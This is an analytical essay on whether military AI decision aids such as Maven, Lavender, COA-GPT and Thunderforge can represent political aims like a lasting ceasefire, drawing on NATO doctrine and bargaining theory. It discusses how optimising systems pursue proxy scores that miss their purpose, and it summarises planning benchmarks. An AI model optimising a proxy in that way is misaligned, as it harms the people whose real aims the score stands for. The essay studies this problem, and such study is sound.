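# Can Military AI Decision Aids Represent Political Settlement?

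## Military decision aids, war aims and political settlements

A military decision aid, or decision-support system, is software that gathers data and gives a decision-maker information, rankings or options. Armed forces use these aids to combine reports from satellites, drones and intercepted messages, to find and rank targets, and to compare plans. Governments fight wars for political ends, such as a secure border or a lasting peace, but the software seldom represents those ends.

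Suppose that two states have been at war for four months. One side's air staff asks its software how best to weaken the enemy's coastal missile force, which threatens shipping in a strait. The top-ranked option is a strike on the headquarters of the general who commands that force. The strike is lawful, because the general is a combatant, the building is a military headquarters and no civilians live near it. The strike hits its target. But the general had been talking to mediators, and was the only officer whose order to stop firing all the missile brigades would have obeyed. A month later both governments want a ceasefire, but the enemy government can no longer promise that its brigades will keep one. Political scientists who study war as a form of bargaining call this a commitment problem, meaning that a deal is hard to reach when a party cannot credibly promise to keep it later. The software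 made no mistake by its own criteria, but none of those criteria represented a possible agreement.

### Decision aids and the levels of war

*Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the many systems that people lump together as "military AI", dates decision-support systems to the 1970s, when they relied heavily on intricate decision trees. Newer ones learn patterns from large amounts of data. The survey describes what these systems do using US Air Force colonel John Boyd's four-step model of decision-making (observe, orient, decide, act). In the first two steps, the software turns raw intelligence into a picture of the situation, as the Maven Smart System does for US forces. In the third, it can generate, evaluate and rank courses of action, which are the candidate plans a staff compares before a commander chooses one.

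The commander is free to disagree with the ranking. Under NATO's *Allied Joint Doctrine for the Planning of Operations* (2026), the alliance's current guide for planning staffs, a commander who hears the comparison may accept a plan, change it, merge it with another or order a new one. Still, the way options are presented affects people's choices, and Wood and colleagues list this framing effect among the ways decision aids may weaken careful judgment.

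Military planners divide war into levels. At the strategic level governments set aims and provide resources, and at the tactical level units fight. At the operational level, between these two, commanders plan and run campaigns meant to turn tactical action into strategic results. Within NATO, direction starts with the North Atlantic Council, the political body of the member states, and passes through the alliance's military headquarters in Europe to joint force commands and then to the land, air and naval components, which send their plans back up for approval. CSET, a research centre on technology and security at Georgetown University, reports that commanders want AI decision aids most at the operational level, where they must absorb a great deal of information quickly. The strike on the general was a tactical success and an operational gain, but it did harm at the strategic level.

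### The targeting cycle

NATO's *Allied Joint Doctrine for the Conduct of Operations* (2025) describes joint targeting as selecting and prioritising targets and matching capabilities to them to create the effects that the commander's objectives require. NATO defines a target as any area, structure, object, person or group against which forces can use lethal or non-lethal means for a physical or psychological effect. The United States considers this definition too broad and reserves the right to follow its own doctrine in coalition targeting.

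Staffs repeat the work in a cycle, which the US Joint Chiefs of Staff, in a guide for students of targeting, divide into six phases:

1. The staff takes the end state and the commander's objectives as its starting point.
2. Analysts develop targets, which involves identifying and vetting them, and put them in order of priority.
3. Specialists work out which weapon or other capability would produce the wanted effect.
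4. The commander decides and assigns forces.
5. Units plan the mission and carry it out.
6. Analysts assess the result, which feeds the next round.

A 2018 revision of US doctrine renamed the last phase from "assessment" to the narrower "combat assessment" (Joint Chiefs of Staff, 2018). The political purpose of the war enters this cycle in the first phase, as a few sentences in a directive. Software that scores targets and weapons is used mostly in the second and third phases, on data about sites, movements and blast effects. Anything the directive says about peace has to be carried over into those data, and in the hypothetical case it was not.

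### End state and termination criteria

Planning doctrine links military actions to a political end state, which should prevent this. NATO defines the end state as a political-strategic statement of the conditions for an acceptable conclusion, and expects the political authority to write it well before committing forces. Planners then work down from the end state to objectives, which lead to it; decisive conditions, which give a marked advantage over the opponent or materially help to achieve an objective; effects, which are recognisable changes in a system's behaviour or physical state; and actions, which produce the effects.

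For the missile war, the chain might start at the bottom with an action, the strike on the headquarters. Its effect is that the brigades lose their central command. The decisive condition is that they can no longer fire together, and the objective is that they no longer threaten the strait. The end state is open shipping under a ceasefire that neither government wants to break. The links hold up to the objective, but the objective does not lead to the end state, because the ceasefire depended on the central command that the strike removed.

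US doctrine distinguishes between military and political success in its vocabulary. According to the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *JP 5-0*, the main US publication on joint planning, strategic planning gives the president and the secretary of defense options and advice. Operational planning translates national guidance into activities that achieve objectives and attain "the military end state". A force can reach a military end state while the political question that started the war remains unresolved.

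Termination criteria are the conditions that justify ending an operation. They may be military or non-military, and NATO warns that they can change after leaders have approved them. NATO doctrine is a little unclear about who sets them. The strategic commander determines them under the 2025 operations doctrine, but the political-strategic level defines them under the 2026 planning doctrine. Lower headquarters copy the criteria into their own plans and check progress against them. NATO adds that in most cases termination involves both sides accepting terms "to ensure a lasting settlement".

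So the doctrine describes the settlement in prose. A commander can weigh a paragraph on lasting settlement against a list of targets, but a program that sorts the list can use the paragraph only after someone has turned it into a rule, a label or a number.

### Measuring tasks and measuring results

Staffs already turn parts of their plans into numbers when they assess progress. A measure of performance records whether a force carried out a task, such as clearing thirty kilometres of road of mines. A measure of effectiveness records whether the task brought the intended change, such as lorries now using the road without an escort. NATO attaches measures of performance to actions and measures of effectiveness to effects. It wants assessment staff to refine the wording of both kinds of measure during wargames, in which planners play a course of action against an opponent before carrying it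 out.

A military task can be completed without having its intended effect. Engineers may finish work on a road on time, but drivers may stay at home because gunmen still watch it. NATO therefore tells staffs to keep performance and effectiveness separate, and adds that assessment must not become mechanistic. It also describes strategic assessment as much more than the sum of the reports from below. This caution is sensible because lorries on the road are evidence of security in one district, but very little evidence of whether the district will accept the authority that patrols it.

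US planners have long known that effects on systems other than the enemy's military are harder to create, predict and measure, particularly when they involve religion or the adversary's mind. Armed Forces Journal's *Maligned and misunderstood* (2009) reprints a passage making this point from the joint planning doctrine of the time.

### Ceasefires, agreements and settlements

"Ending the war" covers several outcomes. War termination is the process by which fighting stops, through agreement, exhaustion or the collapse of one side. A political settlement is an arrangement of power and rules that the main parties accept, or at least do not fight to overturn. Legitimacy is the degree to which a population or other states accept an authority or a use of force as rightful.

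Fighting can stop without a settlement. The 1953 armistice ended the battles in Korea, but no peace treaty followed in the next seventy years. Parties can also sign an agreement that fails to settle the conflict. All the main parties to the war in Vietnam signed the Paris accords in January 1973, but North Vietnamese troops took Saigon in April 1975. Northern Ireland went from ceasefire to agreement to settlement, with relapses. The Provisional IRA declared a ceasefire in 1994, broke it in 1996 and renewed it in 1997. The Good Friday Agreement followed in 1998, and voters north and south of the border approved it. The power-sharing government it created has collapsed more than once, but the large-scale violence has not returned.

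NATO treats a settlement as fragile during the handover of security to local authorities and for some time after. If foreign forces hand over too soon, security may deteriorate until they have to return, but if they wait too long, the local government may come to depend on them. Where people do not see the handover as legitimate, the desired end state "is unlikely to endure".

These differences matter for software because some outcomes are easier to record than others. A ceasefire and the signing of an agreement both have dates. A settlement can be judged durable only after years without a new war, and by then the commanders who used the decision aid have long since moved on. An engineer who wants to represent "peace" in a system will therefore be strongly tempted to use the ceasefire.

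### Objectives, constraints and proxies

A decision aid might give each candidate plan *x* a military score *m*(*x*), such as the expected number of missile launchers destroyed. If it ranks plans by this score, it searches for the *x* with the largest *m*(*x*), and *m* is its objective function, the quantity that a system tries to maximize or minimize. A constraint is a limit that a recommended plan may not break, whatever its score. For example, if *d*(*x*) is the expected number of civilian deaths and *D* is the most that the commander will accept, the system discards every plan with *d*(*x*) > *D* before it ranks the rest.

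In their standard textbook on artificial intelligence, Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig describe the field as building agents that do the right thing, as defined by the objective people give them. Wood and colleagues cite this definition but decline to use it because "right thing" is apt to confuse ethical and legal debate. The general's case illustrates the confusion, since the strike was the "right thing" when measured by launchers destroyed.

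The number of launchers destroyed is a proxy for the safety of shipping. Proxies are unavoidable, but they become less reliable when they are used as targets. This is known as Goodhart's law, after the British economist Charles Goodhart, who made the point about monetary policy in 1975. The launcher count may track the danger to ships closely until a staff has to raise it. The staff will then go after old launchers in the open, which are easy to hit and seldom fire, so the count will rise without making the ships any safer. Political proxies have the same weakness. Violent incidents may fall because people have accepted a new order, or because one side is resting its troops before fighting again in the spring. A program that searches thousands of plans for the highest score makes the problem worse, because it is more likely than a staff officer to find plans that score well without serving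 their purpose.

### Four ways to represent a political aim

A system can treat a political aim as a constraint, an input it shows to the user, an outcome it forecasts, or the objective it maximises, and the choice changes its advice. Three plans for the missile war, with invented figures, illustrate this. Plan A, the strike on the headquarters, has a military score of 90 and a 20% chance of leading to a ceasefire that lasts a year. Plan B, a strike on the missile depots, scores 70 and has a 45% chance of leading to such a ceasefire. Plan C, which jams the brigades' radars, scores 50 and has a 50% chance.

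| The political aim as | Example | Plan at the top of the list |
|---|---|---|
| Constraint | No plan may kill a person who is in contact with mediators. | B |
| Input | A note beside plan A: "This general is talking to mediators." | A, with the note |
| Forecast | Each plan carries its estimated chance of a year-long ceasefire. | A, with "20%" beside it |
| Objective | The system ranks the plans by that chance. | C |

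A designer could also combine the two quantities and rank plans by *m*(*x*) + *w* × *s*(*x*), where *s*(*x*) is the chance of a lasting ceasefire in percentage points and *w* is a weight. Plan A ranks first when *w* is below 0.8, plan B when it is between 0.8 and 4, and plan C when it is above 4. Choosing *w* is a political judgment about how much military gain a better chance of peace is worth, and someone has to make it, whether a minister or a contractor setting a default.

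The four ways also require very different kinds of knowledge. For the constraint and the input, someone must know that the general is talking to mediators and be willing to enter that information, but a foreign ministry may refuse if the channel is secret. The forecast and the objective need a model of how the enemy will behave after the strike. CSET distinguishes predictions based on physical laws from predictions about human interaction, for which accurate models and direct observations are lacking. Predicting a ceasefire is the second kind. A commander who sees 45% beside plan B and 50% beside plan C can disregard the difference, but a system that maximises the figure will rank C first because of it.

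There are three main views on representing political settlement in military decision aids. Supporters argue that designers should include war termination, legitimacy and post-conflict order, because planners will tend to sacrifice these goals if their planning leaves them out. Sceptics about modelling argue that political outcomes depend on choices and meanings that no system can calculate, so putting a number on those outcomes would mislead. Critics of fast targeting argue that the speed and volume of strikes crowd out political judgment, however well the software represents political considerations.

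## What the targeting and planning systems now in use calculate

Maven Smart System is the US armed forces' main AI decision aid, and the best documented of the systems now in use. It grew out of Project Maven, which the Pentagon founded in 2017 to bring AI to its forces. Google was an early partner but withdrew in 2018 after its employees protested, and Palantir, a data-integration company, took over the work. The fullest public account is *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, by the Washington think tank CSIS, which draws on demonstrations, press reports and unpublished Palantir documents. Maven had more than 20,000 users in May 2025. Palantir claims the number doubles every six months, which would put it at roughly 80,000 a year later.

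### From sensor to strike

Maven starts by gathering data. At US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, it drew on 179 sources in 2024, and people in the industry told CSIS that the number has since grown considerably. Drone video, radar images, intercepted signals and documents used to be in separate systems, and analysts sometimes had to compare printouts from terminals in different places. Maven puts them on one map, along with the positions of friendly forces and civilian populations.

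Computer-vision models then search the images for objects such as vehicles and put a yellow box around each possible target. An analyst confirms or rejects the label. This check matters because, in tests that became public in 2024, Maven identified objects correctly about 60% of the time, while analysts working with the army's 18th Airborne Corps were correct 84% of the time. *Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026), a CSET report on decision aids, also warns that image classifiers can report a wrong label with high confidence.

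When a user selects a detected target, an algorithm proposes and ranks aircraft or other assets that could strike it. In public demonstrations, it compares them by time to strike, distance and fuel. A jet ten minutes away that has to refuel first might rank below a drone twenty minutes away with fuel to spare. The formula is not public, so outsiders do not know how much weight each factor carries.

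The user picks the target before this ranking appears, so the ranking affects only what will hit it. If the target were the missile general's headquarters, Maven would compare ways of striking it. Even a perfect account of the general's talks with mediators would barely affect the choice between a jet and a drone. The staff would have to consider a political aim earlier, when deciding which targets to pursue and in what order.

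The user can order the strike from the same screen and then watch the result through drones and satellites. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said in March 2026 that this process used to involve eight or nine systems, and people had to move detections from one to the next. The surveillance feeds can show that a headquarters has collapsed, but not whether its brigades will obey whoever takes over.

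### Twenty people and two thousand

The best-known figure for Maven's value comes from *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024), a CSET study of how the 18th Airborne Corps developed the system in a series of exercises called Scarlet Dragon. With Maven, a targeting cell of roughly 20 people matched the performance of the cell of more than 2,000 that handled urgent targets in the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Many people regard the 2003 cell as the most efficient in US military history.

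The comparison is of how many people a headquarters needs to reach a given level of performance. Probasco does not define that performance, which might be the number of targets processed in a day or the minutes between detection and firing. The conditions also differed, because the 2003 cell worked in a war against an enemy that moved and hid, whereas the Scarlet Dragon exercises begin with simple simulations and end with live fire at practice targets. Later accounts tend to omit these details. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco write that 20 people in 2022 did targeting work that had required 2,000 in 2003, which sounds as if both groups did the same work.

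The corps's commander, General Michael Kurilla, also judged the project's developers by how efficient targeting became, not by whether they met software milestones. Army leaders now hope that Maven will let units make 1,000 high-quality decisions an hour, including decisions to dismiss a target. If 20 people shared those decisions equally, each person would have 72 seconds per decision. That is enough time to check a label against an image, but hardly enough to consult a foreign ministry about a general.

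### What language models add

Large language models let Maven's users ask questions in ordinary English. They can also search thousands of detections from the vision models for patterns over time. Sean Batir, a former chief technology officer for Maven at the US agency that analyses satellite imagery, said the language models help analysts interpret an adversary's intent and develop courses of action. One tool, Maven Threads, works on documents that users upload. The Washington Examiner's *Understanding the Pentagon's push to become an 'AI-first fighting force'*, citing the Washington Post, reported that Maven and Anthropic's model Claude together suggested hundreds of targets in the Iran war.

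A language model, unlike a program that sorts a list, can read the paragraph in which a directive describes a lasting settlement. An officer could upload a diplomatic report on the general's contacts and ask how a strike would affect them. The political aim would then be an input, but only if someone had the report and thought to upload it. The answer would be advice in prose, and there is no public evidence that it would change the order in which Maven lists targets or aircraft.

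In 2026 Anthropic refused a contract that would have allowed "any lawful use" of Claude, because it wanted to keep its bans on mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous lethal weapons. According to CSIS, the Pentagon responded by labelling the company a supply-chain risk. Anthropic has challenged the label in court, with mixed results. SpaceX, OpenAI and Google have agreed to provide their technology on the Pentagon's classified networks.

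### Gospel, Lavender and Delta

Much less is known about the systems that Israel has used in Gaza, and most of what is known comes from journalists and short official statements. Gospel recommends buildings and other structures as targets. The Israeli military said in 2023 that the system automatically extracts up-to-date intelligence and gives a recommendation to an analyst, who compares it with their own judgment. The military has not said whether the recommendations are based on a score, and it has not published one.

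The journalist Yuval Abraham, citing six Israeli intelligence officers, reported in +972 Magazine in April 2024 that Lavender rated people in Gaza from 1 to 100 on how likely they were to belong to the armed wing of Hamas or Islamic Jihad. He reported that it used surveillance data, such as a person's contacts and membership of messaging groups. The Israeli military disputes this account, saying that it does not use AI to identify terrorists and that Lavender is a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources.

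According to Abraham, the central calculation is a threshold. The system lists every person *i* whose rating *r*(*i*) is at least *T*, the cut-off that officers choose. Lowering *T* lengthens the list and adds more people who belong to no armed group. Choosing *T* therefore has political consequences, but the rating measures only membership. A commander negotiating a ceasefire and one who had sworn to wreck it would both score close to 100.

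Ukraine's Delta is closer to a shared map. It combines drone video, satellite images, sensor data and reports from troops to show units where enemy and friendly forces are. There is no public evidence that Delta itself maximises a number, but Ukraine does run an incentive scheme in which drone units earn points for hits confirmed on video and exchange them for equipment. The points reward military damage, so a unit earns none for a local truce.

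### Ammunition and air tasking

Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco ask what decision aids could do beyond the targeting work Maven is known for. They define a decision aid by six functions. It takes in data, produces information suited to each user, lets users build their own displays and workflows, automates steps such as drafting orders, shares its information with other users, and connects to existing military software.

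One of the two case studies is the supply of ammunition to artillery units, which may run short if Maven speeds up their firing. A staff has to forecast how much each unit will need, check what it has, order the difference and plan the deliveries. Maven already holds the target lists from which a staff could make the forecast. With data on stocks, lorries and roads, it could also keep a draft order up to date for a commander to approve. Every quantity involved is physical, and a wrong forecast shows up within days as an empty or overfull depot. A political aim has no obvious place in this calculation, except perhaps where convoys must cross land whose people resent them.

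The other case study, the planning of air strikes, depends on political guidance. US forces start planning each day of air missions 72 hours beforehand. In the first 12 hours, they turn guidance from above into a directive. Over the next two days, with some overlap, staffs develop and rank targets, match them with weapons, allocate aircraft and write the orders. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco think software can help most with the target list, the allocation and the orders. They compare allocation to parcel delivery, because planners have to get weapons from bases to targets with a limited fleet, and firms such as FedEx already solve problems of this kind every day.

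In a textbook version of the allocation problem, each target *j* has a priority *p*(*j*). The program looks for a schedule that maximizes the total priority of the targets struck, given the available aircraft, crews, weapons and fuel. The schedule can reflect a political aim only if someone has changed *p*(*j*) or removed *j* from the list. The program would schedule the general's headquarters early, since it has a high priority and no note about mediation.

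The military already uses a no-strike list to exclude targets, and better software could make that list more dependable. Staffs now keep target lists in spreadsheets and slides, often in several versions. If analysts move a building to the no-strike list, a planner with an old copy may still schedule an attack on it. A shared database would remove that error. Plans for a settlement could also affect the choice of weapon, which depends on whether the commander wants to disable a building temporarily, disable it permanently, or destroy its contents. A government that expected to need a power station after the war could ask for it to be disabled only temporarily. The software would then carry out a decision about post-conflict order without containing any model of that order.

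Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco leave the 12 hours of guidance out of their analysis as "primarily strategic planning", which they intend to cover in a later paper. They do mention that a decision aid could feed a commander's guidance, strategic intent and priorities directly into the air-tasking software, which would give planners the political aim as an input. Speeding up only the other 60 hours also carries a risk. If software cut them to 12, guidance would take up half the cycle and be an obvious place to save more time. Their report lists pressure to reduce the time and people in decision cycles among the dangers of these systems.

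### How research planners score their plans

Planning tools deal with whole courses of action, so they come closer to the choice between plans A, B and C in the missile war. *COA-GPT* (Goecks and Waytowich, 2024) describes an early example from the US Army Research Laboratory, built on OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo. A user typed in a mission, the terrain and a list of forces, and the model wrote plans within seconds. The researchers then ran the plans in a modified version of the strategy game StarCraft II. The mission was to cross a river by several bridges, destroy all hostile forces and seize an objective on the far side.

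The scoring was simple enough to write on one line. A plan earned 10 points for each unit that advanced over a bridge and for each enemy unit neutralised, and lost 10 points for each unit that retreated over a bridge and for each friendly unit lost:

*R* = 10 × (advances + enemy units neutralised − retreats − friendly units lost)

A plan in which 8 units cross, neutralise 10 enemy units and lose 3 of their own scores 150. If the enemy instead agrees to withdraw after losing 2 units, and the same 8 units cross without loss, the plan scores 100, although the attackers hold the same ground and both sides lose fewer units. The game could not produce the second outcome anyway, because the model could order its units only to advance and attack whatever they met, or to engage a particular enemy unit. The model had to explain why each plan was "acceptable", meaning that it balanced cost and risk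 against advantage, but the explanation earned no points.

COA-GPT did well by this measure. Goecks and Waytowich simulated each version 50 times. The text-only version beat the earlier AI methods on average even without human help, and the best version after human feedback came within 3.4% of an expert player's mean score. COA-GPT lost more friendly units than the other methods, possibly because it gave its orders once, at the start, and could not adjust them. The Army Research Laboratory was still developing COA-GPT in July 2026, when it tried the system in a large army exercise in California. The laboratory's *Army data researchers reshape Soldier-AI collaboration to strengthen, accelerate battlefield planning* (2026) describes COA-GPT as an experimental testbed that now has a shared map on which officers can draw their intentions.

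Newer research planners use longer lists of criteria. *IFPV* (2026) scores each candidate plan from 1 to 5 on each of five criteria, which are how smooth the path is, how well it avoids threats, how it uses resources, how well it coordinates tactics, and how feasible it is to engage the target. It ranks the plans by a weighted sum of these scores, then tests them against a simulated opponent. *WARBENCH* (2026), a test of language models' military decisions, scores decision quality out of ten, with up to 3 points each for choosing targets and allocating forces and up to 2 each for timing and preserving one's own force.

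These lists suit a tank battle better than an occupation. *Adversarial Course-of-Action Generation* (2026) tests its planner on five types of scenario, including humanitarian evacuation and urban stability operations, in which troops try to keep order in a city. Its doctrinal score covers clarity of objective, intelligence preparation, balance between different arms, supply, risk reduction, and tempo. A patrol plan for a city could score well on all six even if the residents saw the patrols as an invading army. The researchers acknowledge that the score is limited, and it is a research diagnostic, so it would be unfair to treat it as the army's idea of success.

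### Thunderforge and Agent Network

The Pentagon wants similar tools for its regional headquarters. In March 2025 its Defense Innovation Unit, which buys commercial technology, chose Scale AI to build a prototype called Thunderforge, with software from Anduril and Microsoft (DefenseScoop, 2025). The US commands for the Indo-Pacific and Europe were to use it first. According to Defense One (2025), the planned uses were developing campaigns, allocating resources across a theatre, and strategic assessment. Strategic assessment could in principle include political results.

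Most public information about how Thunderforge works comes from its maker, Scale AI. The company's *The Agentic Revolution in War* (2026) describes how AI agents, programs that carry out tasks in several steps, run military simulations for planners. A planner types a request, the agents set up and run the simulation, and other agents summarise the results and may start new runs with different settings. The aim is to try thousands of variations and show planners the courses of action "with the highest likelihood of mission success". One of the first simulators Scale AI connected, SAFE-SiM, models missions from the seabed to space, including trade-offs in supplies and forces.

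Thunderforge makes forecasts, and whether they represent a political aim depends on how mission success is defined. Plan A probably ranks first if success means only that the missile brigades can no longer fire together, but another plan may rank first if success also requires a ceasefire that lasts a year. The Scale AI paper doesn't define the term, and it describes the simulations as "physics-based", which suits missiles and fuel better than negotiations. Elsewhere it describes a possible future group of agents, one of which examines political and economic shifts. That agent would supply an input, but the description of the prototype doesn't include it.

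The advertised results concern speed. Scale AI's *Test More Courses of Action (COAs) and Plan 36% Faster* claims a 36% cut in strategic and operational planning time. The claim appears to be broader than the result behind it. *Media Monitor* (2026), summarising a Breaking Defense item about the same material, reports that planning teams in an independent test finished mission analysis 36% faster than control groups, with output at least as good. Mission analysis is only one step in planning, and it comes before the staff has any courses of action to compare.

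Agent Network, which the Pentagon launched in June 2026, uses AI agents for targeting. The Department of War's *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting* says that the agents continuously scan intelligence and operational systems and give commanders options "within seconds". It says that the network does not select or strike targets by itself, but does not give the criteria the agents use to choose or rank the options. Defense One's *Agentic-AI tools aim to give US commanders new target options ‘within seconds’* (2026) reports that a defence intelligence security official from outside the programme said it would be nearly impossible to govern all the agents now spreading through the department.

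### A planning test that includes legitimacy

Scale AI has also produced the clearest public example of political material in a test of planning software. *MA-Bench* (Lafuente-Mercado, Sincero and colleagues, 2026) gave language models ten invented crises, each described in ten to twelve staff documents, and asked for a mission analysis. Another model graded the briefs against 1,257 requirements that planning experts had written.

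In one crisis, the United States sends forces to protect civilians in Cuba after Russia and China have vetoed a UN resolution. The documents call the legitimacy of the American case a strategic "center of gravity", the military term for a source of strength that the whole effort depends on. The president has also ordered the staff to prepare plans for regime change in case he decides on it. One item requires the brief to recognise the tension between these two tasks and the need to keep them apart, "in fact and in perception". A brief that merges them fails the item, which is worth 5 points, while the most important items are worth 9.

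The models often missed judgments of this kind. The best one satisfied 62% of all requirements. Across the models, the pass rate was 58% for requirements that one document stated outright and 33% for those that a planner had to infer. Most failures were omissions. In the Cuban case, Claude Opus 5 listed the regime's weaknesses and recommended publishing evidence of the killings, but never explained how protecting civilians would weaken the regime. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues had no briefs by human staffs for comparison, so the scores do not show that officers would do better.

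The test treats legitimacy as an input that a competent planner must notice and carry forward. A planner earns credit for stating the tension and does not have to estimate the probability that Cubans or other governments would accept the operation. This form of representation is modest but useful, because a commander who never reads about the tension is unlikely to ask about it.

### Absent or undisclosed

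The table compares each system with the four ways of representing a political aim. "None" means the published calculation cannot include a political aim, and "unknown" means the relevant part of the calculation is not public.

| System | Known calculation | Political aim |
|---|---|---|
| Maven Smart System | Labels objects; ranks strike assets by time, distance and fuel | Input, if a user supplies it |
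| Gospel | Recommends structures; score not public | Unknown |
| Lavender, as Abraham reported it | Compares a membership rating with a cut-off | None |
| Delta | Displays forces on a map; no known score | Input, if a user supplies it |
| Air-tasking software (proposed) | Schedules strikes by target priority | Constraint, through the no-strike list; input, through guidance |
| COA-GPT (2024) | Adds points for advances and kills, subtracts them for retreats and losses | None |
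| Thunderforge | Forecasts mission success by simulation | Unknown; a forecast if "success" includes political conditions |
| Agent Network | Presents options; criteria not public | Unknown |

No system in the table is known to maximise a political outcome. The evidence for this is firm only for the research planners, whose scoring rules are public. It is weaker for the systems in military use, because information about them is restricted. Probasco deliberately left out details of Maven because it is an operational system, and Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco say that classification limits their knowledge of current tools. A command may also keep political limits outside the software, in a directive or a lawyer's advice, where they can still stop a strike.

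Maven's users can build their own displays and tools, so some headquarters may already have a field for "in contact with mediators" that no public demonstration shows. An officer who opened the general's file would see the warning, but it would not change the ranking of aircraft that could reach the general's headquarters.

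## The case for building political aims into the software

People who want political aims in decision aids start from the formula *m*(*x*) + *w* × *s*(*x*), where *m*(*x*) is a strike's military score, *s*(*x*) is its score for supporting a lasting ceasefire, and *w* is the weight on that second score. Sorting strikes only by military score is the same as setting *w* to zero. They argue that every ranking contains a judgment about what matters, so a designer who leaves peace out has judged it to be worth nothing. With *w* at zero, two strikes that each destroy ten launchers will rank equally, even if one also destroys the enemy's ability to make a deal.

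Commanders can consider a political settlement even when the software gives it no weight, but they choose only among the options that reach them. If the software ranks 200 targets and the staff briefs the top ten, the commander never hears about the depot ranked fortieth, even if striking it would have suited the peace talks much better. In their policy memo *AI Decision Support Systems*, Rosen and Anderson-Samways make the general point that these systems structure a decision before a person gets involved. They warn that a system may keep recommending escalation because it optimises tactics and takes too little account of political consequences. As remedies, they propose accountability, testing, purchasing standards and training, but they do not propose adding political aims to the ranking criteria.

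A target's military and political effects often come from the same source. The missile general scores highly as a target because thousands of soldiers obey him, and their obedience would also let him stop them firing. A radio network that coordinates an attack can also carry the order to end it. Leaving political effects out of the ranking therefore creates a systematic error rather than a random one, because ranking by military value tends to put the people and equipment that a ceasefire will need near the top of the list.

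The argument is much weaker when the options have the same political effect, as when a staff chooses between a drone and a jet for one target.

### Older and newer versions of the argument

The demand that military plans include an ending is much older than the software. Fred Iklé argued in his 1971 book *Every War Must End* that leaders who choose war owe their country a military and diplomatic strategy for ending it on good terms, according to Michael Krepon's 2013 essay of the same name on Arms Control Wonk. Iklé, who later ran policy at the Pentagon under Ronald Reagan, thought that starting a war was much easier than ending one successfully, as Bryen notes in *There is No New Thing Under the Sun* (2019). He also warned against sending troops merely to demonstrate resolve, and against punishing an enemy by bombing targets whose loss would not help to defeat its forces. A system built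 on his advice would therefore keep the military score and also account for how the war would end.

Zócalo Public Square's *Where We Go Wrong in War* says people must judge every act in a war by both political and military criteria. Governments are tempted instead to leave the fighting to generals and the politics to civilians. Just before the 2003 invasion of Iraq, General Tommy Franks told the deputy secretary of defense, "You pay attention to the day after". A targeting system with fields for weapons and fuel but none for a political settlement repeats this division every time someone uses it.

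The closest recent statement of this case for software is *Decision-Based Artificial Intelligence and the Strategic Reordering of Military Power* (Annett, 2026), an essay from the US National Defense University. Annett argues that ethical, legal and policy constraints work better when built into a model's objectives, interface and escalation thresholds than when applied through occasional outside reviews. She also wants measures of decision quality to include how well commanders can control escalation. The essay reports no test of these claims, and it is mainly about letting people exercise authority at machine speed. Annett sees an advantage in decisions that narrow an opponent's choices, which may conflict with a settlement, since an opponent with no choices left cannot accept an offer. A related proposal, *Synthesized Command & Control*, would embed the commander's intent and operational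 limits in AI systems, but this would cover a settlement only if the commander's orders did.

### What a settlement model would contain

Designers could build on political scientists' research into how wars end. James Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, asked why states fight when they could agree beforehand on the outcome they expect from the war and both avoid the losses of fighting.

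Fearon supposes that states A and B are dividing something worth 1 in total, such as territory. If they fight, A wins everything with probability *p*, and the war causes losses of *c*ₐ to A and *c*ᵦ to B, whoever wins. War is worth *p* − *c*ₐ to A, which will accept any larger share. War is worth 1 − *p* − *c*ᵦ to B, which will accept any deal that gives A less than *p* + *c*ᵦ. Any division that gives A a share between *p* − *c*ₐ and *p* + *c*ᵦ is better for both than fighting. The width of this bargaining range is *c*ₐ + *c*ᵦ, the two states' combined losses from war.

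Fearon illustrates it with two players who can split $100 or pay $20 each to fight for all of it with even chances. Fighting is worth $30 on average to each player, so both gain from any split that gives each at least $31. The result assumes that the two sides can divide the prize, that they do not enjoy gambling, and that they know there is one true probability of victory, even if they disagree about what it is. Fearon thinks these assumptions are mild. When a prize such as a throne looks indivisible, states can usually add money or link the dispute to another one.

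A settlement model would therefore start with the stakes, the chance of winning and each side's cost of fighting. Military planners already estimate something like the chance of winning. The costs are harder to estimate because Fearon measures them relative to what a state hopes to gain. A government that values a strait highly has a low cost of war by this measure, even if it expects heavy losses.

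Since a range of acceptable deals nearly always exists, the theory has to explain why states fail to reach one. One of Fearon's two main explanations is private information. Governments know things about their own strength and resolve that the enemy does not, and they have reason to exaggerate both to get a better deal. If both players in the $100 game are certain of winning, each values the fight at $80, and no split can satisfy both. Fighting can correct such beliefs. Branislav Slantchev, reviewing two books on how wars end, explains that battlefield results are much harder to manipulate than diplomacy and bring the two sides' expectations closer together. A settlement model would need to represent each side's beliefs and estimate how a strike would change them. The enemy's leaders may lower their hopes of winning if they know that a missile destroyed their depot, but probably won't if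 they think a careless soldier started a fire there.

The other explanation is the commitment problem, which Fearon traces to one side's incentive to break the deal later. Powell (2006) traces several kinds of commitment problem to large, rapid shifts in power. A successful air campaign can cause such a shift, which makes the attacker's promise to keep a deal less credible. Suppose that the prize is worth 100, the attacker has a 60% chance of winning and each side would lose 10 by fighting, whoever wins. A deal that gives the attacker 60 leaves the defender 40, which is better than the 30 it can expect from fighting. But if the defender thinks that the attacker's chance will reach 85% within a year, it will expect the attacker to demand at least 75 then. The defender would keep no more than 25, so if it cares mainly about the long run, it will fight now.

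Distrust can also make a state fight for total victory. Reiter argues in *How Wars End* that a country may refuse limited terms if it fears the enemy will break them. The Allies made no serious offers to Germany after January 1943, which Fearon, in *Fighting rather than Bargaining*, attributes largely to their belief that no deal with Hitler was enforceable. But only about a quarter of wars between 1815 and 1992 ended with one state annexing another or replacing its regime, by Reiter's count as Slantchev reports it. Fearon also concedes that long wars that distrust seems to explain often end in negotiated settlements.

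An outside power may enforce a peace agreement. Walter (1997), in *The Critical Barrier to Civil War Settlement*, found that between 1940 and 1990 negotiation ended 55% of wars between states but only 20% of civil wars. Formal negotiations took place in 17 of the 41 civil wars she studied, and nearly all of them produced at least a draft ceasefire. Walter argues that civil wars are harder to settle because an agreement requires both sides to give up their separate armies, so neither can protect itself if the other cheats. Negotiations always succeeded when an outside power agreed to enforce the terms, and usually failed when none did. Outside powers may prefer to guarantee deals that already look promising, so the record may exaggerate their effect.

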